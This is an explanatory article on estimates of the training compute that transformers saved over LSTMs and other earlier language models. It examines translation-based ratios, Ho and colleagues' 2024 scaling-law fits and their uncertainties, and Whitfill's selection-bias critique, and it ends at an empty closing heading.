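# How much training compute the transformer saved over earlier language models

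## What is being measured, and the comparisons made before 2024

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Until about 2017, most of the best ones were recurrent networks, which read a passage in order and carry a memory forward. That year a team based largely at Google introduced the transformer, which relates all parts of a passage to one another directly, and it soon became the dominant design. In March 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that older designs, mostly recurrent networks, would have needed 7.2 times as much training computation to predict text as well as a transformer. Their conference paper of December 2024 gives 9.6 times. Both figures have wide error bars, and several rougher estimates preceded them.

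### How the two architectures process text

Both kinds of model work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A recurrent network processes them one at a time. After each token, it computes a new list of numbers, the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the incoming token. Everything the network can use from the earlier text has to fit in that list, and a plain recurrent network quickly loses information about early tokens. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, was the main form before 2017. It adds a memory cell with three gates, which control how much new input enters the cell, how much old content stays and how much of the cell reaches the output. The gates slow the loss of information, but a word 400 tokens back can still affect the next prediction only if information about it survives 400 updates.

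*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which has no running memory. For every token, the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. In an operation called attention, it compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In a language model, a mask hides all later tokens so that the model can't use the token it is predicting. Attention reaches a token 400 places back in a single step, just as it reaches the previous token.

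Parallel training, which people often credit for the transformer's savings, shortens training time but does not by itself save arithmetic, because the number of operations is the same whether they happen together or in sequence. An LSTM must finish one token before it starts the next, even though the whole text is already available during training. A transformer can process every token in a passage at once, which keeps a graphics processor (a chip that does thousands of multiplications simultaneously) busy.

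A transformer could need fewer training operations than a recurrent model for two reasons. Vaswani and colleagues argued that short paths between distant tokens make long-range patterns easier to learn, which would let a transformer learn more from each operation. They also pointed out that an attention layer uses fewer operations than a recurrent layer on short passages. For a passage of $n$ tokens and vectors of width $d$, the number of operations grows as $n^2d$ for attention and as $nd^2$ for recurrence. With a 50-token sentence and their base model's width of 512, the recurrent layer needs roughly ten times as many operations, leaving aside constant factors and the transformer's other layers. When $n$ is larger than $d$, the attention layer needs more.

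### Loss, training compute and the compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually judge whether one language model matches another by comparing their loss, the average error in predicting each next token of a test text. The error on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the loss is measured in nats per token. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, the same uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

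The cost side is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain the standard approximation

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ the number of training tokens. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives $2N$ operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. A model with 100 million parameters and a billion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The formula leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the passage, which was small for the models Kaplan and colleagues trained. It also works tolerably for an LSTM, which likewise uses each weight about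 once per token.

A scaling law connects the loss to the resources. Ho and colleagues start from a form that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to transformers in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data because text can't be predicted perfectly. The middle term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the last term is the loss added by having finite data. The scaling exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast these two terms shrink as the model and data grow. With a fixed compute budget $C$, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens, so each budget has a best split between model size and data, and a lowest achievable loss. Plotting that loss against compute gives one curve per architecture, and the saving is the horizontal gap between two such curves.

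*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain to compare enhancements that developers add to a model after its main training, such as access to a web browser or worked examples in the prompt. The gain is $C'/C$, where $C$ is the compute used to train the enhanced model and $C'$ is the estimated training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same performance. Ho and colleagues applied the measure to architectures, so an innovation that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss has a gain of 2. A gain of 7.2 means that an older design needs 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to equal a transformer that used 10¹⁸.

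An important condition of the recipe is that both models make the best use of their compute. If the older model was badly sized or badly tuned, the ratio also includes the effect of that. Davidson and colleagues also warned that a gain holds for a particular benchmark. They measured each gain only at the scale of the paper that introduced the technique, though they knew that some techniques help large models more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, later accounted for this dependence on scale by defining the gain as a function of compute.

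### The translation comparisons

The transformer began as a translation system, and the first estimates of what it saved come from translation. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared it with Seq2Seq, an LSTM-based system from 2014, on English-to-French text. They put Seq2Seq's training at 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The base transformer's full training run took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, and its developers told them that it had reached Seq2Seq's quality about 20% of the way through. The sum is short:

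$$\frac{4.0 \times 10^{19}}{0.20 \times 3.3 \times 10^{18}} \approx 61.$$

The same paper has a second comparison that people quote much less. The transformer's advantage over GNMT, Google's translation system of 2016, was only 9-fold. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which uses GNMT to represent recurrent networks, describes an encoder and a decoder of eight layers each, built from LSTM cells. Both figures therefore compare the transformer with an LSTM system on the same language pair, yet they differ by a factor of almost seven. Part of the difference arises because the transformer had to match a higher translation quality in GNMT's case. The rest reflects two years of improvement in recurrent translation, including the addition of attention to recurrent networks, which the 61-fold figure includes in the transformer's advantage. The 9-fold figure is therefore a better guide to the value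 of the architecture itself.

The larger number is still cited more widely. Ho and colleagues quote it to illustrate a compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues then credit them with a 60-fold estimate for the move from LSTMs to transformers, although Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2-fold.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives a different range, 20 to 50 times. The range comes from a table in which Vaswani and colleagues list the translation quality and training compute of the transformer and its rivals. The lower end divides 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the base transformer's 3.3 × 10¹⁸, and the upper end divides 1.2 × 10²¹ by the large transformer's 2.3 × 10¹⁹. Sanderson and colleagues describe the 7.7 × 10¹⁹ as an English-to-French figure, but the table lists it under English to German. This error doesn't change the ratio, but what the ratio compares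 is a bigger problem.

Both of the older systems in these ratios are ensembles of ConvS2S, a convolutional network that processes text through sliding windows and is not recurrent. An ensemble is a group of separately trained models that pool their predictions, and each ensemble here took about eight times as much compute to train as a single ConvS2S model. Teams built ensembles to gain a little more quality, and training eight copies of one network is unlikely to be the most compute-efficient way to reach a given score. Replacing them with the LSTM ensembles from the same table barely changes the ratios, which become 55 and 48, but replacing them with single models lowers the ratios to between about 3 and 7.

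| Older system | Type | Language pair | Older system's compute (FLOP) | Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Ratio | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | LSTM | English–French | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 61 | Hernandez and Brown |
| GNMT | LSTM | English–French | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 9 | Hernandez and Brown |
| ConvS2S ensemble | Convolutional | English–German | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 23 | Sanderson and colleagues |
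| ConvS2S ensemble | Convolutional | English–French | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 52 | Sanderson and colleagues |
| GNMT, single model | LSTM | English–German | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 7 | Table in Vaswani and colleagues |
| ConvS2S, single model | Convolutional | English–German | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3 | Table in Vaswani and colleagues |

The single-model ratios are not exact gains either. In the last four rows, the transformer also translated better than the system beside it, so it would have needed less compute to match that system, and the true gain would be higher. The ratios may also overstate the gain, because Vaswani and colleagues estimated operations instead of counting them. They multiplied training time by the number of graphics processors and by an assumed speed for each type of chip. For the base transformer, 12 hours on 8 processors at 9.5 trillion operations a second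 gives the reported 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. This method overcounts operations for a recurrent network that leaves its processors partly idle, so some of the transformer's apparent saving in operations may reflect only its shorter training time.

Even a clean translation result would not establish how much compute the transformer saves in language modelling. A translation system sees the complete source sentence and usually handles a few dozen tokens at a time, whereas a language model may have a thousand tokens of earlier text to draw on, which should favour the architecture that reaches distant tokens more easily. Translation researchers also use a different measure, BLEU, which scores the overlap between a system's output and human reference translations. BLEU and loss can move in opposite directions. Vaswani and colleagues trained their base model with label smoothing, a technique that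 discourages overconfident predictions. Without it, perplexity improved from 4.92 to 4.67 while BLEU got worse, from 25.8 to 25.3. Two systems with equal BLEU can therefore have quite different losses, and the compute needed to match one measure is a poor guide to the compute needed to match the other. Hernandez and Brown called it an open question how far their efficiency trends extend to other tasks.

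### Distance in the text, and scale

Two papers from before 2024 compared LSTMs and transformers trained side by side on tasks other than translation, and both hint that a single number may not describe the compute saved.

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same collection of web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens, and measured the loss at each position in the passage. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the beginning but fell behind on later ones. This fits the account of memory above, and it means that the transformer's average advantage will be small on short passages and larger on long ones. The comparison holds the number of parameters equal, not the training compute, so it cannot yield a compute-equivalent gain.

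Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, compared LSTMs and transformers at equal compute, though on speech. They trained networks of different sizes to predict the next stretch of audio in a corpus of 23,000 hours of voice commands and queries. For each architecture, they fitted a curve for the lowest loss attainable with a given amount of compute. Both curves level off at the same irreducible loss. The loss above that level is proportional to compute to the power −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for transformers, so halving it takes 63.5 times as much compute with an LSTM and 33.7 times as much with a transformer. The LSTM did better at small sizes, and the transformer overtook it as the models grew.

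The difference between 0.167 and 0.197 looks minor, but it changes what a compute-equivalent gain is. If the exponents were equal, the two curves would run parallel on a logarithmic plot and the gain would be the same everywhere. With unequal exponents the gap keeps widening. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the LSTM's compute gives a gain that grows with the transformer's compute $C$ as

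$$C^{\,0.197/0.167 \,-\, 1} \approx C^{\,0.18}.$$

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.5, and a thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 3.5. These curves come from fairly small models trained on speech, not text. But if language models behave in the same way, the amount of compute the transformer saves depends on the budget, and at a small enough budget the LSTM uses compute more efficiently.

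## How Ho and colleagues estimated the gain in 2024

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's advantage from published results instead of training LSTMs and transformers side by side. They collected test scores that researchers had published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted one formula to all of them. This gave them far more models than any earlier comparison, but those models differ in size, training data and date as well as architecture. The formula has to correct for the other differences to isolate the transformer's effect.

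### The dataset

Every model in the dataset has a perplexity score on at least one of three standard tests. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles and share the same test text, though WikiText-103 has a much larger training set and vocabulary. Penn Treebank is older and consists mostly of newspaper text. Ho and colleagues chose these three because researchers had used them for many years, which let them compare a recurrent network from 2012 with a transformer from 2023.

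Ho and colleagues found about 410 models in 226 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The analysis required each model's perplexity score, publication date, parameter count and training set size, and about 231 models had all four. Where a paper didn't give the parameter count, they took it from another paper or calculated it from the description of the network's layers. They left out models that look up stored text while predicting, models that learned from another model's output, and a few other kinds that they expected to scale differently.

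For the transformer estimate, Ho and colleagues count 103 transformers and 127 other models. The others are mostly recurrent networks such as the LSTM, but they include state space models, a newer family that also carries a running memory forward. The result is therefore a gain over a mixture of alternatives, not over the LSTM alone. The main analysis keeps at most three models from any one paper, which removes about 50 models, because near-identical models would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The two counts add up to 230, so it is unclear whether the transformer estimate uses all the models or the smaller set.

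Ho and colleagues define $D$ as the size of the training set, so their compute estimate, $6ND$, ignores how many times a model passed through the data. Some of the papers report between 100 and 1,000 passes, and for those models $6ND$ is far below the number of operations used in training. Counting every pass also has a drawback, because a model learns much less from text it has already seen many times. Ho and colleagues tried other definitions when they estimated the overall rate of progress, but they do not report the transformer gain under them.

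### A scaling law that includes the date

Ho and colleagues start from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and add the publication date. They assume that better methods make a given model behave as if it were larger, and a given training set as if it held more text, and that both effects grow exponentially. For a model published in year $Y$, with $Y_0$ as a reference year, the effective quantities are

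$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{(\alpha_{\text{year}}/\alpha)(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{(\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta)(Y-Y_0)}.$$

The predicted loss is then

$$L = \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}.$$

The two coefficients on year capture every improvement other than scale, including better data. In the March version, before any adjustment for transformers, they are 0.004 for parameters and 0.036 for data, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.068 and 0.040. One year of progress therefore has the same effect as using about 2.5 times as many tokens and only about 6% more parameters. Together, these gains halve the compute needed for a given loss roughly every eight months.

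Ho and colleagues dropped the irreducible loss $E$ from the formula because their data were too noisy to fix its value. When they put it back as a check, its estimate was near zero for WikiText-103 and the scaling exponents hardly changed. Without $E$, the formula implies that more compute could remove all of the loss, so a percentage reduction in "reducible loss" is here a percentage reduction in loss.

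They chose this formula after comparing 15 candidates, each with six strengths of a penalty that pulls the fitted numbers towards zero, making 90 combinations. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, which meant setting one language model aside, fitting the formula to the rest, predicting the missing model's loss, and repeating this for every model. The chosen formula, which they call model 7, gives each of the three tests its own $A$ and $B$ but uses the same exponents and rates of progress for all of them. Its predictions account for about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Another candidate, model 10, scored slightly better, but it has two more parameters and gives each test a separate rate of progress, which makes the result harder to interpret.

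### The transformer term

To measure the transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues add one more number, $\gamma$. For every transformer in the dataset, the predicted loss becomes

$$L_{\text{transformer}} = \sigma(\gamma)\left(\frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}\right), \qquad \sigma(\gamma) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}.$$

The formula is unchanged for every other model. The function $\sigma$, called a sigmoid, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and Ho and colleagues use it because it makes the fitting more stable. The central estimate of $\gamma$ in March, 2.97, gives a multiplier of about 0.95, so a transformer should have a loss about 5% lower than a non-transformer with the same number of parameters, amount of data and publication date.

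Because this comparison holds the date fixed, it is narrower than the 61-fold figure from translation, which included everything that had improved since 2014. Holding the date fixed also makes the gain hard to estimate. The earliest decoder-only transformer in the dataset, the kind that predicts text from left to right, dates from 2018, so architecture and date are closely linked, and the fit has to divide the improvement in later models between a gradual trend and a one-off step. As a check, Ho and colleagues estimated the trend from non-transformers alone for the March version. The halving time was 8.8 months, with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8, which is too wide to establish that non-transformers improved at all.

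Because the formula keeps the multiplier below 1, the fit could not have shown that transformers were worse. An interval for the gain that lies entirely above 1 is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, although the estimates are well above 1. The formula also applies the same percentage to every transformer, regardless of size. Droppo and Elibol's earlier speech results gave a reason to doubt this, since the LSTM did better than the transformer at small sizes and worse at large ones.

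### How a 5% lower loss becomes a large gain

In the last step, Ho and colleagues numerically convert the lower loss into a compute-equivalent gain. They calculate the losses of a transformer and a non-transformer with the same $N$ and $D$, then find how far the transformer's $N$ and $D$ can fall before its loss rises to match the non-transformer's. The gain is the ratio of $6ND$ before the reduction to $6ND$ after it.

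A shortcut shows why the answer is so large. Suppose that developers always split their compute between model size and data in the best way. At the best split, the two terms of the loss stay in fixed proportion as compute grows, and the loss falls as

$$L \propto C^{-g}, \qquad g = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

If the transformer lowers the loss by a fraction $r$, a non-transformer needs enough extra compute to lower its own loss by the same fraction. The gain is therefore

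$$\text{gain} = \left(\frac{1}{1-r}\right)^{1/g}.$$

With the transformer term in the formula, the March estimates are $\alpha = 0.079$ and $\beta = 0.029$, which give $g \approx 0.021$. At that value, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 4.8%, so a 4.6% advantage, the central estimate in March, is equivalent to almost ten times as much compute.

| Reduction in loss, $r$ | Gain by the shortcut |
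|---|---|
| 3.0% (lower end of the March interval) | about 4 |
| 4.6% (central estimate) | about 9 |
| 7.0% (upper end) | about 31 |

These figures, which do not replace the published ones, illustrate how a modest uncertainty in the loss becomes a large one in compute. Going from 4.6% to 7.0% more than triples the gain.

The result is just as sensitive to the exponent, because halving $g$ squares the gain. Ho and colleagues quote an exponent of about 0.048 from Kaplan and colleagues' work on transformers. With that value, a 4.6% advantage would correspond to only about 2.7 times the compute. Ho and colleagues say the loss in their own core fit falls roughly as $C^{-1/20}$, which is close to Kaplan and colleagues' value. But 1/20 is nearer to the average of Ho and colleagues' $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and with the best split of compute, the same estimates give about $C^{-1/40}$. Much of the 2024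 gain therefore comes from how slowly the loss falls in this fit, not from the transformer's 5% advantage alone.

### The March and December estimates

Ho and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty in the gain. They built a new dataset by drawing models at random from the original one, putting each model back after drawing it, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. They then refitted the formula and recalculated the gain. They repeated this 100 times. Their main estimate is the median of the 100 gains, and the confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 90% or 95% of them.

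The same method produced both sets of results:

| | March 2024 preprint | December 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the intervals | 95% | 90% |
| Reduction in loss | 4.6% (3.0 to 7.0) | 5.4% (3.8 to 6.9) |
| Gain at 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) | 9.6 (4.3 to 34.5) |
| Gain at 10²² FLOP | 6.6 (3.2 to 28.2) | 8.4 (4.2 to 19.5) |
| Exponent for parameters, $\alpha$ | 0.079 (0.040 to 0.226) | 0.117 (0.052 to 0.159) |
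| Exponent for data, $\beta$ | 0.029 (0.018 to 0.076) | 0.018 (0.012 to 0.052) |

The December intervals cover 90% of the bootstrap results instead of 95%, which makes them narrower. If the gains roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval for March would run from about 3.7 to 34, almost the same width as December's, so the later paper is not much more precise. The upper ends are unstable in both papers because, with 100 bootstrap rounds, the top of a 95% interval depends on the two or three largest results.

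The December paper gives two different ranges for the gain. Its results section has the new interval of 4.3 to 34.5, but its summary of findings still gives the rounded March interval, "between 3x and 46x". Quoting that range with the 9.6 estimate mixes the two versions. Ho and colleagues explain that the numbers changed because they went through the data again and corrected errors. Their explanation refers to their estimates of the overall rate of progress, but the transformer estimate uses the same dataset.

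The shortcut gives a gain of about 9 for March, against the published 7.2, and about 35 for December, against 9.6. They differ because the shortcut combines the central estimate of each parameter, whereas each bootstrap round uses a complete set of parameters fitted together, and those parameters depend heavily on one another. The central estimates in the December fit imply that the same training set becomes worth 18 times as many tokens each year, while the same model becomes worth a third fewer parameters. Neither figure is believable by itself. Ho and colleagues point out that in their core fit, when one of these two rates is high the other is low, and only their combined effect is reasonably well determined. The median over complete fits is therefore the better summary, but the large gap for December suggests that the data constrain the underlying curve poorly.

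The headline figures also assume a training compute of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well outside the data. Ho and colleagues chose it because it was the scale of the leading models of the time. About 80% of the models in their dataset with a known training compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, so 10²⁵ is a thousand times the top of that range. At 10²² FLOP, which the data reach, the gain is slightly lower and the interval considerably narrower.

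The gain rises slightly between the two budgets, from 6.6 to 7.2 in March and from 8.4 to 9.6 in December, probably because of the way the numerical procedure shrinks $N$ and $D$. The rise is not evidence that the two architectures scale differently, because the formula gives both the same exponents and gives the transformer the same percentage advantage everywhere. In the shortcut, which always uses the best split between parameters and data, the gain is the same at every budget.

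### How much depends on the formula

The bootstrap intervals account for variation in the data but not for the possibility that the formula is wrong. To examine this, Ho and colleagues added the same transformer multiplier to other candidates from the cross-validation. In March they used the ten best combinations of formula and penalty. Most gave a gain close to that of the main formula, but one formula, model 12, gave a notably larger gain. In model 12, progress over time lowers the whole loss by one common factor instead of acting separately on parameters and data. By the reported scores, the ten best combinations use only five different formulas, so the check was narrower than "ten models" suggests.

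The December check covers 13 formulas, each with its best penalty. Most again agree roughly with the main one, but three now give notably larger gains, and the chart uses a logarithmic scale that runs up to 10,000. Ho and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty between formulas is plausibly "fairly large". The interval of 4.3 to 34.5 does not account for this uncertainty, so the real range is wider than the published one, especially at the upper end.

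Epoch AI, the research organisation where most of the paper's authors worked, was even more cautious in its summary of the March version. It warned that the statistical model "cannot reliably estimate the impact of specific innovations", although the same summary equates the transformer with almost two years of progress. The paper recommends experiments to measure individual innovations.

Model 13, one of the candidate formulas, has no constant multiplier. It gives transformers and non-transformers their own scaling exponents, so the compute saved can grow or shrink with the budget, and a single number may not describe it. In March, its average squared error on held-out models was slightly higher than the main formula's (0.0501 against 0.0486 at their best settings). In December, after corrections to the data, model 13 had the lower error at every strength of the penalty (0.0438 against 0.0468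 at best). The December text nevertheless repeats the March statement that the main formula outperforms model 13. Ho and colleagues don't report what gain model 13 implies, and the difference in error is too small to settle whether the gain depends on scale. But Gundlach and colleagues later found in training experiments that the gain from LSTM to transformer does depend on scale.

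## The transformer's share of progress, and doubts about the data

Ho and colleagues also expressed the transformer's gain as a share of all algorithmic progress in language models between 2014 and 2023. They put the share at about 20% in the March preprint and 23% in the December paper. Gundlach and colleagues later obtained a much larger share from training experiments. The share depends on both the transformer's gain and the total gain from all improvements in those nine years, and the total is at least as uncertain as the transformer's gain.

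### How a gain of seven becomes a fifth

Ho and colleagues take the total to be about 20,000. In other words, the methods of 2014 would have needed about 20,000 times as much compute as those of 2023 to reach the same performance. The March and December shares are then

$$\frac{\log 7}{\log 20{,}000} \approx 20\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\log 9.6}{\log 20{,}000} \approx 23\%.$$

The calculation uses logarithms because gains multiply. If one innovation cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of 10 and a second cuts it by another factor of 10, the total gain is 100-fold, and each deserves half the credit. Dividing 10 by 100 would give each a tenth and leave the rest unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, a 7.2-fold gain is about a fifth of a 20,000-fold gain, because five 7.2-fold gains multiply to about 19,000.

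A fifth on this scale is more than it sounds. Without the transformer's 7.2, the total of 20,000 would fall to about 2,800.

A 7.2-fold gain equals 2.8 halvings of the compute needed for a given performance, or about 23 months of progress if each halving takes eight months. Both versions of the paper accordingly equate the transformer with "nearly two years" of progress. The December version's 9.6-fold gain equals 3.3 halvings, which would take 26 months at the same pace but only 20 months at the 6.1-month halving time given by that version's main formula.

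Ho and colleagues do not give an interval for the share, but they put it at "more than 10%" in their summary, which fits the low end of the gain's interval. Calculating the share across the gain's whole interval gives 12% to 39% for March and 15% to 36% for December.

Ho and colleagues separately estimate the effect of only one other innovation, Chinchilla scaling, a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. The earlier rule, from Kaplan and colleagues, favoured larger models trained on less text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had only about 1.7 training tokens per parameter. For each compute budget, Ho and colleagues found the lowest loss under the old scaling law, then calculated the compute needed to reach the same loss under the new one. The lower figures in the table are for models the size of GPT-2, from 2019,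 and the higher ones are for models the size of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022.

| | March 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, gain | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) | 9.6 (4.3 to 34.5) |
| Transformer, log share | 20% (12 to 39%) | 23% (15 to 36%) |
| Chinchilla scaling, gain | 1.75 to 4 | 1.25 to 1.6 |
| Chinchilla scaling, log share | 6 to 14% | 2 to 5% |

The corrections to the data can't explain why the Chinchilla gain shrank, because this calculation doesn't use the dataset. In the March figures, the two innovations could have had similar gains, since a gain of 4 lies inside the transformer's interval. In the December figures, the ranges no longer overlap. The comparison is slightly unfair to Chinchilla scaling, because its gain grows with the budget and the transformer's figure assumes a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, well above PaLM's.

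### The total of 22,000

The unrounded total of 22,000 comes from extrapolating a halving every 7.5 months over nine years. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive and point out that no comparison in their dataset shows a gain of even 10,000.

One harmless reason is that observing such a gain would have required someone in 2014 to train a model with 22,000 times the compute of an equally good model from 2023, and early researchers are unlikely to have had budgets of that size. But some innovations may help only in large models, and others may stop helping as models grow. In that case, the 22,000-fold saving was not available at any one scale. Ho and colleagues say their work gives no compelling evidence that a very small model with every modern improvement could match a much larger old one.

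The share is sensitive to the pace of progress behind the total. For a halving time of $T$ months, the nine years contain $108/T$ halvings, so

$$\text{share} = \frac{\log_2(\text{gain}) \times T}{108}.$$

The December paper's main formula gives a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months for $T$. With the gain fixed at 9.6, the share would range from 10% to 34%. The table's interval of 15% to 36% includes none of this uncertainty.

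The gain and the total also come from different fits. The total comes from formulas without a transformer term, which count the transformer's contribution as part of the general trend over time. Giving the transformer its own term should slow the remaining trend, but in the March central estimates it raises the yearly efficiency improvement from about 2.6 times to about 4.3 times. If the gain and the total both came from the fit with the transformer term, the transformer's share would be about 13%. That figure is no more trustworthy than 20%, because combining central estimates from these fits gives unreliable results, but the published fraction does not describe a single consistent model.

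The transformer's one-fifth share is a share of algorithmic progress, not of the overall improvement in language models. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the overall improvement to greater compute and only 5 to 40% to algorithms. They calculate these ranges using Shapley values, which average how much a factor adds to predicted performance over every order in which the factors could be added. Between an LSTM from 2016 and the dataset's first transformer from 2018, the December version attributes 83% of the improvement to the larger model and 18% to more efficient use of data. The formula used for this calculation has no transformer term, so the 18% reflects two years of the general trend and does not measure the architecture's effect.

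### What changed along with the architecture

The dataset has few models from before 2017, and by the time its first transformers appeared, researchers were also training larger models on more text. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of scale and algorithms are hard to separate because the two improved together. Their formula includes model size, data and date, but leaves out several other things that changed at about the same time.

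One doubt concerns tokenization. Around the time of GPT, OpenAI's first transformer language model, researchers began to use fragments of words as tokens instead of whole words. Ho and colleagues cite a result that this change alone cut the perplexity of an earlier LSTM by about 30%, which is a 0.36 nat reduction in loss. The transformer's whole estimated advantage is about 5% of the loss, or less than 0.2 nats at a loss of 3.5 nats. If transformers in the dataset used fragments more often than LSTMs did, a noticeable part of their advantage could come from tokenization. Ho and colleagues expect the switch to appear as a one-time improvement that may exaggerate progress from GPT onwards.

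They have a reasonable defence. Most models tested on the same benchmark had vocabularies of similar size, and adding vocabulary size to the formula changed the halving time only slightly, from 8.4 to 8.0 months in March and from 6.1 to 5.5 in December. But this check covers only the overall pace of progress. They report no similar check for the transformer term, which is more vulnerable to this problem because the switches in tokens and architecture came so close together.

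The training text changed too. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text, with the total amount held constant, lowered a 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Their formula can't separate better data from better algorithms. In the December version, they report that about 85% of the models had trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text, and about 2% on neither. The remaining 13% or so had trained on the test text. These were probably mostly large models trained on web text, and so mostly transformers, which would make the newer architecture look better than it was. When Ho and colleagues fitted only the 85%, they got a halving time of 5.7 months, close to the original 6.1, but this fit again had no transformer term.

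Ho and colleagues did not control for context length, the amount of earlier text a model can use. They roughly estimate that longer contexts may have reduced the loss each year by 10 to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. It is debatable whether this is a flaw in the transformer estimate, because Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind on later tokens, so the ability to use a long passage is part of the transformer's advantage. An estimate from short passages would miss some of that benefit, while one that compares short-context LSTMs with long-context transformers would also include the effect of the longer passages.

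Fitting only the older architectures could have shown how much progress happened without the transformer, but the December attempt was as uninformative as the one in March. Its 90% interval for the halving time was −11.7 to 8.0 months. A negative value means the compute needed for a given performance was rising.

Ho and colleagues also give a reason why the estimated gain may be too low. If the transformer made it practical to use far more compute in training, some of the improvement they attribute to compute also depended on the transformer. This is plausible because transformers are easier to train in parallel. But a compute-equivalent gain compares the compute that two architectures need to reach the same performance, so it doesn't capture whether anyone would have paid for the larger training runs without the transformer.

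### Whitfill's objection

A more technical doubt concerns the scaling exponents. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued that the fitted exponents are biased if laboratories decide how much compute to use in the light of how good their algorithms are. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms in a given year. Whitfill adds a term $\varepsilon$ for how far a laboratory is ahead of or behind the trend. For simplicity, the argument keeps only the data part of the scaling law, which in logarithms becomes

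$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta\varepsilon.$$

The fit leaves out $\varepsilon$ because nobody observes it. This doesn't bias the fitted $\beta$ if $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the amount of data $D$. But if laboratories with better algorithms use less data, their models do well despite small datasets, so extra data seems to help less than it really does and the fitted $\beta$ is too small. The estimated yearly rate of progress, $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, is then too high. If laboratories with better algorithms use more data, the estimated rate is too low.

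Whitfill doesn't know which case holds, and both are plausible. Good data engineering and good algorithms may go together because the same strong teams produce both. But a laboratory that is already ahead has less need to spend money on scaling up.

There is some evidence that the fitted exponent is too small. In training experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues, and in a later reanalysis of them, $\beta$ is about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the March preprint. The experiments kept the algorithms fixed, so selection can't have affected them. If the exponent were the only error, Ho and colleagues would have overstated the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. Because growth compounds, dividing the growth rate by nine reduces the total from 22,000 to about 3, which is less than the gain they assign to the transformer alone.

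Whitfill also ran a simulation using the real dataset sizes and publication dates from Ho and colleagues' data. Whitfill set the true rate of progress to 45% a year, drew the hidden differences between laboratories at random, and varied their correlation with dataset size. The standard method estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and at 93% when it was −0.5.

The simulation shows only that the bias could be large. Whitfill had to assume how much laboratories differ, which affects the results, and warns against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously. The factor of nine comes with a similar warning that it is "very much a first-pass argument", because the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

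### What a wrong exponent does to the transformer's gain

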